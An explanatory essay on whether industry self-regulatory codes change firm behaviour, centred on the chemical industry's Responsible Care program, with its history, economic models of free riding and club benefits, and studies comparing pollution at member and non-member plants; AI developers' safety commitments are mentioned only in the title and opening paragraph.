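# Industry self-regulatory codes: do they change what firms do, and how do AI developers' commitments compare?

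## What an industry code is, and how Responsible Care was built

An industry self-regulatory code (industry code for short) is a set of rules of conduct that firms in an industry adopt together and that go beyond their legal duties. The rules are usually written and overseen by a trade association, which speaks and lobbies for the industry and is funded by its members' dues. Supporters value codes because the people who write them know the business and can revise them faster than a legislature can revise a statute. Critics see many codes as an easy way to look responsible and keep regulators out. Companies that build advanced AI systems have more recently made similar safety promises, which again raises the question of whether firms behave differently when they write rules for themselves.

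The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines self-regulation by who sets the rules. In its report *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), the term covers groups of firms that agree to follow rules they have set themselves, whether they run the whole scheme or share the work with a government (co-regulation). The report draws on 23 cases, from toy safety marks to age ratings for video games. It is useful for understanding how codes operate, but it can't show how often they succeed, because most of the cases had never had an independent evaluation and the report leaves out areas where self-regulation did not work.

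An industry code binds only the firms that belong to the association behind it, while a law covers every firm in its scope. The state can inspect, fine and prosecute firms to enforce a law. If a member breaks a code, the association can only name it publicly, suspend it or expel it.

Governments also run voluntary programs, which are easy to confuse with industry codes. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US pollution regulator, asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995, under a program known as 33/50. A firm joined by writing a letter that pledged a reduction of any size, and it received a certificate of appreciation (Harrison, *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, 2002). The regulator set the goal, and firms chose whether to help meet it. A single firm's own policy also differs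 from an industry code. The chemical company Monsanto, for instance, published yearly reports on its progress toward environmental targets it had set for itself, but it had no obligation to other companies to meet them and could change them alone.

Codes differ in whether firms must adopt them, what they require and who checks compliance. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), the US textile makers' environmental code was optional, and about a third of the association's members adopted it, while the chemical manufacturers made theirs a condition of membership. Most environmental codes prescribe management procedures and let each firm choose its own targets. Some associations rely on members' self-reports. Others use outside monitoring, in which someone independent of both the firm and its association checks compliance. The US chemical distributors' association went furthest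 with this. It sent outside auditors to members' sites and, during the 1990s, expelled a dozen firms that refused to take part in verification. The OECD notes that in financial services, a government may refuse an operating license to a firm that stays out of the industry's scheme.

Environmental codes are also rare. Nash counted only about seven among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. An association that polices its members risks losing them, and a firm that quits still benefits from much of the association's lobbying. The associations with codes mostly represented industries that the public distrusted, that had a few very large firms at the top, and that made products consumers seldom buy directly. The drug industry had no plans for a code. Drug companies also make chemicals, and their products' side effects kill many people, but patients feel the benefits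 themselves.

### From Bhopal to a condition of membership

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, began in Canada. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace it to a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association issued in 1979. When the association later asked its members' senior executives to sign the statement, several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might treat it as the standard of proper care.

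The large companies had a reason to continue. In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured what people thought of it at different distances from its plants. Residents within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself. Those farther away judged Dow by what they thought of the chemical industry, so running a plant well did almost nothing for its reputation among them. King and Lenox, two business school researchers whose work on the American program was the starting point for later studies, call this shared reputation a "reputational commons" because one company's failure damages it for everybody.

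In early December 1984, methyl isocyanate, an extremely toxic gas, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, puts the toll at 3,000 or more dead and some 200,000 injured. That same year, the Canadian association made its statement a condition of membership, then began writing detailed codes to support it.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports industry figures showing that the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry kept falling, from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the unfavorable share rose from 40% to 58%. The main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 member firms, which produced most of the industry's output. It was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation, and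 it was again worried about regulation. Congress had passed the major environmental statutes during the 1970s, and by 1980, Nash writes, managers felt that government officials were running their industry.

The association adopted Responsible Care and required every member to take part. King and Lenox say the members ratified it in October 1989, but Phillips, who later managed the program for the association, gives the date as 31 October 1988. The discrepancy has little effect on the research, since King and Lenox count firms as participants only from 1990.

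Responsible Care exceeded the law by less over time because the law became stricter. By Phillips's account, 87% of the code exceeded regulatory requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. A company could therefore have kept all its original commitments and, by 2002, been doing little more than the law required.

### The rules and who checked them

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles, such as responding to community concerns and reporting hazards promptly. Six codes, containing more than 100 management practices in total, turned these principles into tasks. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, distribution, employee health and safety, and product stewardship, which means looking after a chemical once it has left the factory.

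None of the practices set an emission level. The pollution prevention code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A firm could comply by redesigning its production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by starting a program to use less paper in its offices. The distribution code likewise called for risk reduction "appropriate to the risk level" and left the company to judge what was appropriate. Such rules suit an industry whose plants make very different things, but it is hard to say that a firm has broken them.

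Each year, every company assessed its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. At first, companies had no deadline for putting the practices in place, and only a consultant who compiled the members' results knew how any one company was doing. The association's board gradually tightened the requirements. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 for full implementation and began giving the names of lagging firms to one of its committees, whose members urged those firms to do more. From 1998 each firm had to set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly. Nash reports that in June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some parts of their performance and share the ranking with members but not the public.

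Officially, the association would revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the code. It had never done so when King and Lenox published their study in 2000, though some firms reportedly resigned under pressure. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this restraint, since it often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. Researchers were drawn to Responsible Care because they wanted to know whether a code can work with such limited enforcement, or whether free riding (benefiting from the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it) will undermine it.

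Interviews suggest that firms used their latitude differently. A research team visited 16 mid-sized chemical companies in 1995, and Nash summarizes its work. Some companies had done little except write down their existing practices, while in others senior managers had put substantial money and time into the program. All 16 had begun to audit the safety of their chemical carriers, and all said they now asked much more of their distributors. That uniform answer is probably the best sign in the interviews that the code changed something, though it relies on self-reports from 16 members, with no comparison to non-members.

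Outside checking came late and was limited. From 1994 a member could ask for a "management systems verification". A private consultant hired by the association brought a team of industry managers and outsiders, including a community participant, to interview staff and walk around the plant. The team checked that a system existed, for example that the company had a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. By July 2000 about half the members had gone through the process.

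In 2002 the board voted to require third-party certification, a formal finding by an outside auditor that a firm meets the code. Members argued hard over the requirement, and Phillips lists their objections: audits cost money in a downturn, a paperwork exercise might crowd out the program's ethical spirit, and nobody had shown that management systems improve performance. The majority went ahead anyway, partly because outsiders gave the existing program little credit. Certification became mandatory from 2005, and the association expected certifying plants to take until the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) uses the 2005 date to test the effect of certification on emissions. The auditors certified a company's management system without certifying that the company polluted less.

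### Compared with what?

Suppose that half the plants in an industry belong to companies that sign a code, and that the other half are similar plants whose owners do not. In the year before the code, each group releases 1,000 tonnes of toxic chemicals. Five years later the members release 600 tonnes. They have cut their pollution by 40%, and their association can truthfully say so in its annual report. But the non-members have also gone from 1,000 tonnes to 600. Perhaps a new law forced both groups to install the same equipment, or a cleaner solvent became cheaper than the old one. The members would have made the same cut without the code, so its effect was

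40% − 40% = 0.

A code's effect is the difference between what its members did and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so every study of a code needs a substitute for it. The obvious one is what non-members did, provided that someone has measured that too.

After Bhopal, and a serious release at a similar plant in West Virginia in 1985, Congress passed a right-to-know law in 1986 that created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of toxic emissions, plant by plant. The first reports, covering 1987, were due on 1 July 1988, and more than 19,000 factories filed, according to an EPA timeline (2015). In the years that King and Lenox studied, a plant had to report if it employed at least ten full-time people and either made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year or used more than 10,000 pounds. The list has since grown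 to 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories, according to the EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* Few other industries offer researchers data as good as the chemical industry's. The duty to report does not depend on membership in any association, and the record starts before Responsible Care did.

The inventory still has weaknesses. Plants report their own releases with little oversight and may estimate them instead of measuring them, so Harrison warns that an apparent fall can simply reflect a new estimation method. The inventory counts releases in pounds, which are a poor measure of harm. Harrison and a colleague found that on-site releases in Canada's equivalent register fell 30% by weight between 1993 and 1998, but rose 9% when adjusted for toxicity. Responsible Care also covers worker safety and emergency planning, which emissions data don't measure.

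Timing also makes the code's effect hard to isolate. The public first saw plant-level emissions data at almost the same time as the industry adopted its code, and embarrassment alone may have pushed companies to clean up. Total toxicity-weighted emissions from US chemical plants fell by nearly 50% between 1987 and 1996, the period King and Lenox examined, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the code from that of public disclosure.

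Comparing members with non-members removes influences that act on both groups equally, but it doesn't remove selection bias, which arises when firms that join a code already differ from those that stay out. If companies that already plan to cut pollution join to get credit for it, the code will look more effective than it is. If companies under attack for their pollution join to deflect criticism, it may look less effective. King and Lenox found that in 1990 Responsible Care's members were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and polluted more than their size and line of business would predict.

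The EPA's 33/50 program appears to have achieved much less than its headline figure suggests. Releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, which many people, including the EPA, cited as a success for voluntary action. Harrison points out that more than a quarter of the reduction happened before the program began in 1991. From 1990 to 1995, participants cut their releases and transfers by 55%, while firms that declined to join cut theirs by 36%. The 19-point gap amounted to 11% of the 1990 total. Harrison thinks even that overstates the program's effect, because the firms that signed up may already have been inclined to make large cuts.

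Industry claims still tend not to separate the code's effect from differences that existed before companies joined. The American Chemistry Council has said that companies in Responsible Care have a worker safety incident rate nearly five times better than US manufacturing as a whole and almost three times better than the chemical industry overall. Comparing members with the chemical industry instead of all manufacturing removes a good part of the advantage. The rest could come from the code, or from the size and wealth of member companies, which might have had safer plants before they joined.

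Comparing members with non-members can also understate a code's effect if the code changes what non-members do. King and Lenox suggest two ways Responsible Care could do this. It asks members to audit their suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary, and it may lead the public to expect more of companies that never signed. In the invented example, the code had no effect only if the non-members would have cut their releases by 40% without it. If the code contributed to both groups' cuts, the subtraction would still give zero and miss that effect.

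## Why a code without penalties might fail, and why it might not

The case against a code like Responsible Care begins with the "reputation commons", the reputation that companies in an industry share. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) traces it to missing information. Neighbors, customers and campaigners usually can't see how each company behaves. If they could, they could reward clean companies and punish dirty ones, which would give a company a reason to clean up on its own. Without that information, campaigners may target a company because it is large and well known, whatever its record. A clean company that publishes detailed figures may gain little, since nobody has its competitors' figures for comparison, and it may even attract criticism by giving people more to examine.

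Companies in this position can protect their reputations only together, and each is tempted to ride free on the others' efforts.

### Ten firms and a shared reputation

In a hypothetical industry of ten identical firms, complying with the code costs each firm $5 million a year. Each firm that complies improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $10 million a year, split evenly among all ten firms. If all ten comply, each gains $10 million and comes out $5 million ahead after costs. If none complies, no firm gains anything.

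Now suppose one firm quietly stops complying. Its share of the reputation benefit falls from $10 million to $9 million, but it saves the $5 million cost, so it comes out $9 million ahead instead of $5 million. The temptation is the same whatever the other firms do. If *k* of the other nine comply, then in millions of dollars:

complying yields (*k* + 1) − 5 = *k* − 4

shirking yields *k*

Shirking always pays a firm $4 million more than complying. So all ten firms shirk and end up with nothing, although each would have preferred that all ten comply.

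A penalty can change the result. If the association catches a shirking firm with probability *p* and the penalty costs the firm *F* million dollars, the firm expects to lose *pF* by shirking. Complying pays when

*pF* ≥ 4, or *F* ≥ 4/*p*.

The penalty has to be at least $8 million if the association catches half the shirkers, and at least $40 million if it catches one in ten.

Small communities have punished cheats harshly. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and eleventh-century Mediterranean traders who ostracized merchants for breaking their commercial code. Chemical companies can't legally destroy each other's property or join together to boycott a competitor. That mostly leaves the association's own penalties, known as club sanctions, which a firm can escape by resigning.

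The heaviest penalty an association can threaten is therefore the loss of benefits that only members get. If shirking saves a firm $4 million and those benefits are worth $6 million to it, the threat of expulsion works only if the association catches at least two shirkers in three. If the benefits are worth less than $4 million, expulsion is too weak a threat even if the association catches every shirker.

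Firms can also protect a reputation without changing their conduct, which is harder to do with a fishery. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that fishermen at Port Lincoln in Australia raised their profits and kept the fishery healthier by limiting their own catches of tuna and lobster. To do this, they had to leave fish in the water. King and Lenox point out that a chemical association can instead try to change what the public thinks of pollution, without reducing the pollution.

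### Joining to hide, and relaxing once inside

Benefits reserved for members give firms a reason to join, but the firms with the worst records may want them most. A company can cite its membership in a pollution lawsuit as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent, or after an accident as evidence that it had taken safety seriously. Membership is therefore a kind of insurance, which is worth more to a company that expects trouble. If the association doesn't screen applicants, this may lead to adverse selection, in which poor performers join to look like good ones.

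Moral hazard arises after a firm joins. Membership shields the firm from pressure, so the firm reduces its effort. In the ten-firm example, if nobody checks, a firm profits most by joining, collecting the $6 million of benefits and ignoring the code.

King and Lenox describe such a code as a "smoke screen" because it makes firms look more alike than they are. They compare it to the "market for lemons", an economic term for what can happen when used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Buyers offer a price that reflects the average car, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, a clean company gains little from joining a code that dirty companies also join. Lenox suggests that some clean firms, which he calls loners, may stay out for this reason and improve on their own. Among the members, leaders make improvements while laggards only appear to.

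King and Lenox found that Responsible Care's members were dirtier than expected in 1990, which fits this account but is weak evidence for it. Most of the early participants already belonged to the association when it adopted the code, so they can't have joined to hide behind it. Later entries and exits are better evidence, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or clean ones were leaving from 1991 to 1996. Moral hazard could still have occurred, since it doesn't depend on who joins.

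### Pressure, norms and good practice

Other scholars think this reasoning overstates the importance of formal penalties. King and Lenox group these scholars' arguments under three forces, which sociologists of organizations call coercive, normative and mimetic.

Coercion includes informal pressure as well as formal punishment. An association can embarrass a chief executive by showing other chief executives, in a closed meeting, how far behind the company is. The chemical association believed this shaming was its most effective tool, and it held thousands of meetings and forums a year where companies could find out who was lagging and pressure them.

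Normative forces change what managers want. For example, Responsible Care's product stewardship code rejected the industry's traditional view that its responsibility ended at the factory fence. Managers who accept the wider responsibility will act on it even if nobody checks. Mimetic forces lead firms to copy methods that work, which they learn by meeting other members and comparing methods, and from the code itself, which is partly a manual.

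Any of the three could close the $4 million gap in the ten-firm example. An executive who is sure that breaking the code would be discovered might give up $4 million to avoid embarrassment. Another might give it up because they think complying is right. A third might learn from a competitor about a process that saves $4 million of solvent a year, in which case complying would cost nothing overall.

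If shaming works, the worst performers should improve most, because they damage the industry's name and attract the most pressure. King and Lenox expect the same pattern if the code spreads new norms, since the managers of those firms have the most to change, and if it spreads good practice, since those firms haven't yet made the cheap improvements. But the 1995 interviews at 16 chemical companies suggested that the code had most influence on firms that already had some environmental program, and that information passed more easily among the more advanced ones. Perhaps a company needs some expertise before it can use what others tell it.

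These predictions are hard to tell apart in emissions data because laggards often improve without any code. For example, a plant that has an accidental release one year will look better the next. Comparing members with non-members is more useful. Members should on average improve faster than similar firms outside the code if any of the three forces is strong enough, and more slowly if firms mostly use membership as a shield.

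### Codes as clubs

In the ten-firm example, no firm can keep a good reputation to itself. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) starts instead from benefits that a program can reserve for its members, an idea borrowed from the economics of clubs. A golf club can exclude people who don't pay, and one member's use of the course leaves it available for the others. Similarly, only members of a voluntary environmental program may use its good name, and one firm's use of it takes nothing from another. Firms earn the right to use it mainly by doing what the program requires.

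One such program is ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organization manages its effect on the environment. Potoski and Prakash report in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it could cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. In return, the plant could advertise its certificate, and one manager they interviewed flew an ISO 14001 flag from the plant's flagpole.

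A club of this kind has less trouble with free riding by outsiders, because they can't use its name, but it still has to stop members from shirking. Potoski and Prakash use the word "swords" for the tools that do this, which are outside audits, public disclosure of information about members, and sanctions. A program's sword is strong if it combines all three and weak if its monitoring and sanctions are weak. By that measure, Responsible Care had almost no sword in the 1990s.

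Weak enforcement may be enough if membership is valuable. In the ten-firm example, a firm complies when the chance of detection multiplied by the value of membership reaches $4 million. If membership is worth $40 million, firms will comply even if the association catches only one shirker in ten. *Covenants with weak swords* examines more than 3,000 US plants and finds that those with ISO 14001 certificates cut their emissions more than those without, even though the program's enforcement was weak.

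The club account also gives two reasons why firms break a code. Some cheat, and an outside audit can catch them. Others don't know what the rules require or lack the staff to follow them, which is common among small firms that joined because a large customer told them to. A penalty does little for a firm that doesn't know how to comply, and training or a better management system may do more.

Fewer firms will join a program with strict rules, which can reduce its total effect. Suppose a demanding program attracts 20 firms that each cut their pollution by 5 tonnes, while an easier one attracts 200 firms that each cut 1 tonne. The demanding program cuts pollution by 100 tonnes and the easier one by 200. Trade associations also want every firm to take part, to repair the industry's shared reputation, but if every firm has the same badge, customers can't use it to tell firms apart.

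The weakest part of the club account may be the reward, because somebody has to value the badge enough to pay for it. People who tell pollsters they care about the environment don't always shop that way. Potoski and Prakash cite work by Hainmueller and Hiscox, who found that women were more likely to buy clothes if they learned that the makers belonged to a program to reduce water pollution. The information made no difference to men, or to shoppers in outlet stores. Investors might punish a chemical company for staying out of its industry's code without rewarding it for joining. Companies would then join to avoid the punishment, and managers would have little reason to do more than the minimum.

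### When enough firms comply

In the ten-firm example, one firm's decision changes the shared benefit only slightly. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) models a case in which a single firm can determine whether the industry meets its target. A government sets the target for the industry's total emissions and promises to tax every firm if the industry misses it.

The simplest version of their model has two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns $100, and cutting emissions by *x* units costs a firm *x*² dollars. The government wants to reduce total emissions from 20 units to 16. A tax of $4 a unit would achieve this. Each firm would cut 2 units at a cost of $4, pay $32 in tax on the other 8 units and keep $64.

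If both firms volunteer, each cuts 2 units and keeps $96. If only one does, it has to cut all 4 units and keeps $84, while the free rider keeps $100. So a firm won't volunteer if it expects the other to, but it will if it expects the other not to, because $84 is better than the $64 it would keep under the tax. The industry therefore meets its target with one firm making all the cuts.

The same arithmetic works for ten firms that together have to cut 20 units. The tax would again leave each with $64. If *n* firms share the cut equally, each of them keeps

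100 − (20/*n*)² dollars.

With three volunteers, each would keep about $56, less than the $64 it would keep under the tax, so three firms won't volunteer. With four, each keeps $75, which makes four the critical number. If one of the four dropped out, the other three would give up too, and the firm that left would keep only $64 under the tax. None of the remaining six firms wants to join, because a fifth volunteer would keep $84, while a free rider keeps $100.

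Free riding here makes the cleanup more expensive but doesn't reduce it. The four volunteers spend $25 each, or $100 in total. If all ten firms had cut 2 units each, the total would have been $40.

Dawson and Segerson prove that a critical number always exists in their model. The ten-firm case also has a second stable outcome, in which nobody volunteers because no firm would act alone. Every firm does better with four volunteers than with none, so the firms might be expected to reach four, and a trade association could help them. The model treats all firms as identical, so it can't show which ones would volunteer. Lenox guesses that in the chemical industry the volunteers are the large companies with the most at stake, such as Dow and DuPont. That fits a 1997 European Environment Agency survey, quoted by Dawson and Segerson, which found a lot of free riding by small and medium-sized firms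 in agreements made through trade associations.

The result depends on firms believing that the tax will come if they miss the target, and on the tax costing them more than volunteering does. If the government threatened only to order every firm to cut 2 units, each would keep $96 under the order. If nine firms volunteered, each would keep slightly less than that, so the agreement would hold only if all ten took part, and the industry would gain nothing from it.

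The model also assumes that volunteers do what they promised. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, object that even a voluntary agreement needs enforcement, which costs money. If one of the four volunteers secretly failed to cut its emissions, the industry would miss its target. The government would notice and impose the tax if it measured emissions itself, but might not if it relied on the firms' reports.

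### Acting before the government does

In Dawson and Segerson's model, the government announces its threat. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, ask where such a threat comes from and what happens when firms try to head it off. In their model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby, and the government sets a standard that reflects the pressure from each. Finally, firms produce and sell their goods.

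Because campaigning for a law is expensive, firms may be able to prevent one by voluntarily doing less than it would require. Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth $10 million, but organizing and lobbying for it would cost $4 million. A campaign is then worth $6 million to the public, so a voluntary cleanup worth, say, $7 million may be enough to prevent it. The cleanup has to be worth somewhat more than $6 million because it would stay in place if people campaigned anyway, and pollution would then end up lower than under the law alone.

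In this example, the voluntary cleanup leaves more pollution than the law would have. Yet the public is $1 million better off, because it has avoided the cost of the campaign. The firms are better off too, since otherwise they wouldn't have volunteered. Maxwell and colleagues prove that both sides gain whenever firms prevent a law this way, provided that lobbying by one side doesn't much change how effective the other side's lobbying is.

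A voluntary cleanup does not necessarily bring society closer to the best level of pollution control. In the model, the law itself would be too weak, because consumers are numerous and tempted to leave the lobbying to each other. A voluntary cleanup may be weaker still. It may also go further than the law would, because firms save their own lobbying costs too.

If campaigning for a law costs so much that nobody would do it, firms need to do nothing. As the cost falls, they have to offer more. If it falls far enough, keeping the public satisfied may cost more than fighting the law, and firms may abandon the voluntary effort. Because of free riding, firms that act separately can head off a law in fewer cases than firms that coordinate, so a trade association can help by coordinating them.

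Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on the chemicals in the 33/50 program, whose releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. Pollution might affect who joins such groups or where they live, so the researchers predicted each state's membership from its education level, voting record and other factors. That helps, but well-educated states may also enforce existing laws more strictly. The data cover whole states, so they are weak evidence on whether industry codes contributed to the fall.

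The model also treats a voluntary cleanup as permanent, like a new production process built into a plant. Codes are easier to reverse. If members promise only to follow certain procedures, they can relax once legislators lose interest.

### Conditions the evidence can test

King's summary for the Tuck School puts direct sanctions first among the things an effective code needs, followed by clear and impartial checks on compliance. Together with the models, it suggests five conditions under which a code is more likely to change what firms do:

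- A firm that breaks the code risks a penalty large enough, and likely enough, to outweigh what it saves by shirking.
- Informed outsiders check what members do. King and Lenox use the phrase for people who are independent of the industry but able to investigate a single firm, such as regulators, certifiers or journalists.
- The code sets outcomes that somebody can measure, such as tonnes released, so that a firm can't comply on paper alone.
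- Firms believe that a law will follow if they fail, and that it will cost them more than the code does.
- Complying is profitable for the individual firm, because it lowers costs or attracts customers. In that case, though, the firm might have done the same without a code.

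## Pollution at member and non-member chemical plants

Responsible Care had so little enforcement in the 1990s that its members' pollution records are a good test of whether informal pressure, changing norms and shared know-how are enough to make firms pollute less. Two research teams have used the Toxics Release Inventory to compare members with non-members. Neither found that the code reduced pollution at the average plant, and both found some evidence that members did worse than similar non-members. The size of the difference is uncertain, and the second team's estimate changed between an early draft and the published paper.

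### Comparing one chemical plant with another

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The inventory covers everything from phosgene, once a chemical weapon, to food coloring, so adding up the pounds of every chemical would have been misleading. The researchers instead took the 246 chemicals that had stayed on the list throughout and weighted each by how dangerous it is. The weight is one divided by the size of accidental spill that a company has to report under federal law, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. Ten pounds of arsenic therefore count as 10, and 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol count as only 2.

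The spill weights agreed only moderately with a toxicity scale the EPA was developing and hardly at all with one from Purdue University, although the findings were the same with Purdue's scale.

Large plants also release more than small ones, and making cellulose fibers is dirtier than making industrial gases. So for each line of business in each year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release, and scored each plant on the gap:

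relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

They put the gap on a standard scale, where a positive score means a plant is dirtier than its peers. A company's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more. Because each plant is compared with others in the same business and year, the scores can't show whether the industry as a whole is getting cleaner. To measure that, the researchers used the yearly percentage change in total weighted emissions.

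By these scores, members were dirtier than their peers in 1990. They were also concentrated in dirtier lines of business. Companies that joined during the next six years were dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were the companies that left.

### Slower improvement among members

King and Lenox mainly tested whether a company's score improved from one year to the next between 1990 and 1996. They adjusted for its starting score, its size, how well known it was, how much of its business was in chemicals and how polluting its lines of business were. Members' scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members' scores. The gap was small, since yearly changes in the score typically varied by about 0.4 points, but it was statistically significant. When they compared plants instead of companies, the gap was about half as large and still statistically significant.

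The finding depends heavily on adjusting for each company's starting score. Without any adjustment, membership had almost no correlation with improvement. But dirty companies usually improve faster than clean ones, with or without a code, and members started out dirtier, so they should have improved faster than non-members. After the adjustment, members improved less than non-members that had looked equally dirty at the start.

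Members' slower progress would count less against the code if they only looked dirtier than non-members. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, or may have needed fewer workers for the same output, which would make their emissions look high for their size. Members would then have had fewer cheap improvements left than their scores implied, so slower progress would be unsurprising.

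The second method, a fixed-effects model, accounts for lasting differences of this kind. It gives each company its own baseline and measures whether the company did better or worse than that baseline while it was a member.

Suppose company A belongs to the code throughout and improves by 4 points a year. Company B never belongs and improves by 6 points a year. Company C improves by 6 points a year until it joins in 1993, and by 5 points a year afterwards. A simple comparison of A with B suggests that membership slows a company by 2 points. But A may have old plants and would have been slow anyway. In the fixed-effects model, A's baseline is 4 and B's is 6 whatever the code did, so neither company provides any information about the code. Only C has years both inside and outside it, and the estimated effect is

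5 − 6 = −1.

Most of the 1,500 firms were like A or B. Membership grew by a net 30 firms between 1990 and 1996, so the fixed-effects result probably depends on a few dozen companies that joined or left, and these may not have been typical. The founding members' behavior matters most for judging the code, but this part of the data includes no years when they were outside it.

With the baselines included, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. The estimated gap shrank from 0.021 to 0.009 for plants. For companies it grew from 0.045 to 0.070, but its margin of error nearly tripled. At company level, the fixed-effects model mostly had too little information to settle the question, so it did not prove that the members' slower progress was an illusion. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the code did harm but more confident that it had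 not helped.

### What changed after 1990

The same paper includes a better comparison that has received less attention. King and Lenox used data from 1987 onward to check whether each group's rate of improvement changed once the code began. The founding members belonged to the trade association before it had a code, so the data covered them before and after it began, and the result no longer depended on the few companies that switched groups.

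From 1987 to 1989, future participants and other firms cut their weighted emissions at about the same rate, but their rates then diverged. The table shows how much each group's yearly rate of improvement rose from 1990, in percentage points.

| What King and Lenox compared | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Companies, each with its own baseline | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
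| Plants, each with its own baseline | 19.3 | 10.7 |

In all four rows, improvement sped up more at non-members than at members, and each difference is statistically significant. King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before the code. This fairly describes the company figures, but at plant level members' improvement also sped up, by roughly half as much as non-members'. The plant figures give more weight to companies with many plants, so perhaps the larger members did better than the small ones. A company's total also rises when it buys another plant, but this doesn't affect the plant figures.

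Members were still cutting their pollution, but more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade.

It is unclear why non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped them more than it helped members, perhaps because campaigners and neighbors turned their attention to companies outside it. If so, the code did reduce pollution, but indirectly, by shifting pressure from members to other companies. That would also fit the idea that membership acts as a shield. However, the period before the code is short and covers the first years in which companies had to report, so the earlier rates may not be reliable.

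### Using a company's other plants

Selection bias can make a code look better or worse than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to deal with this bias. These are factors that affect whether a company joins but have no direct effect on its pollution.

The study uses the fact that a company joins Responsible Care as a whole, while pollution happens plant by plant. In its example, Dow might face strong local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, which could make joining more attractive. If Dow joins, the code also covers its plant in Louisiana. But pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants whose owners face such pressure at plants elsewhere pollute differently from other Louisiana plants, the code is the likely reason.

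Suppose there are 200 similar plants in Louisiana. Half of them belong to companies under pressure elsewhere, and 60% of those are in the code. The other half belong to companies without such pressure, and only 20% of those are in the code. The first group releases an average of 102 tonnes per plant and the second 100 tonnes. If the pressure elsewhere matters only because it leads companies to join, the extra 2 tonnes must come from the 40-point difference in membership. The effect of joining is then

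(102 − 100) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 5 tonnes per plant.

The division magnifies any error in the group averages. If companies under pressure in New Jersey moved some polluting work to Louisiana, and this added 1 tonne to the first group's average, the true effect of membership would be 2.5 tonnes rather than the estimated 5.

The researchers measured pressure on a company's other plants by, for example, how much of their pollution fell under strict federal air rules and what kinds of neighborhoods they were in. About a quarter of the companies in the sample had only one plant, so for the full sample the researchers used the share of other plants in the same line of business that were in the code, and whether the company had belonged to the association before the association adopted the code. Companies that joined earlier had done so for the lobbying and public relations, so they had not chosen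 Responsible Care for its own sake when the association made it compulsory.

### A published result and an earlier draft

The version the two researchers published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and its pollution per employee by 15.1%, compared with similar plants whose owners stayed out. Pollution across all plants in the sample was falling by 4% a year, so joining the code would have offset more than three years of that decline.

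Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft had a smaller sample, 2,735 plants of 1,523 firms, and a weaker result. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so they could not rule out that the code had no effect.

The published estimate of 15.1% is the closest equivalent to the draft's 5%, and it lies outside the draft's confidence interval. Both estimates come from the same researchers, who studied the same program over the same years with many of the same plants. A confidence interval allows for chance, given one sample and one method, but not for the researchers' choice of sample and method, which here seems to matter at least as much.

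The draft contains signs of this. Its main estimate compares plants that had the same pollution the year before. Giving each plant its own baseline instead raised the estimate to 11%, which was still not statistically significant. Splitting the period into three-year blocks produced increases of about 9% for 1990 to 1992 and for 1999 to 2001, with smaller ones in between. Even the larger increases passed only a lenient test of significance.

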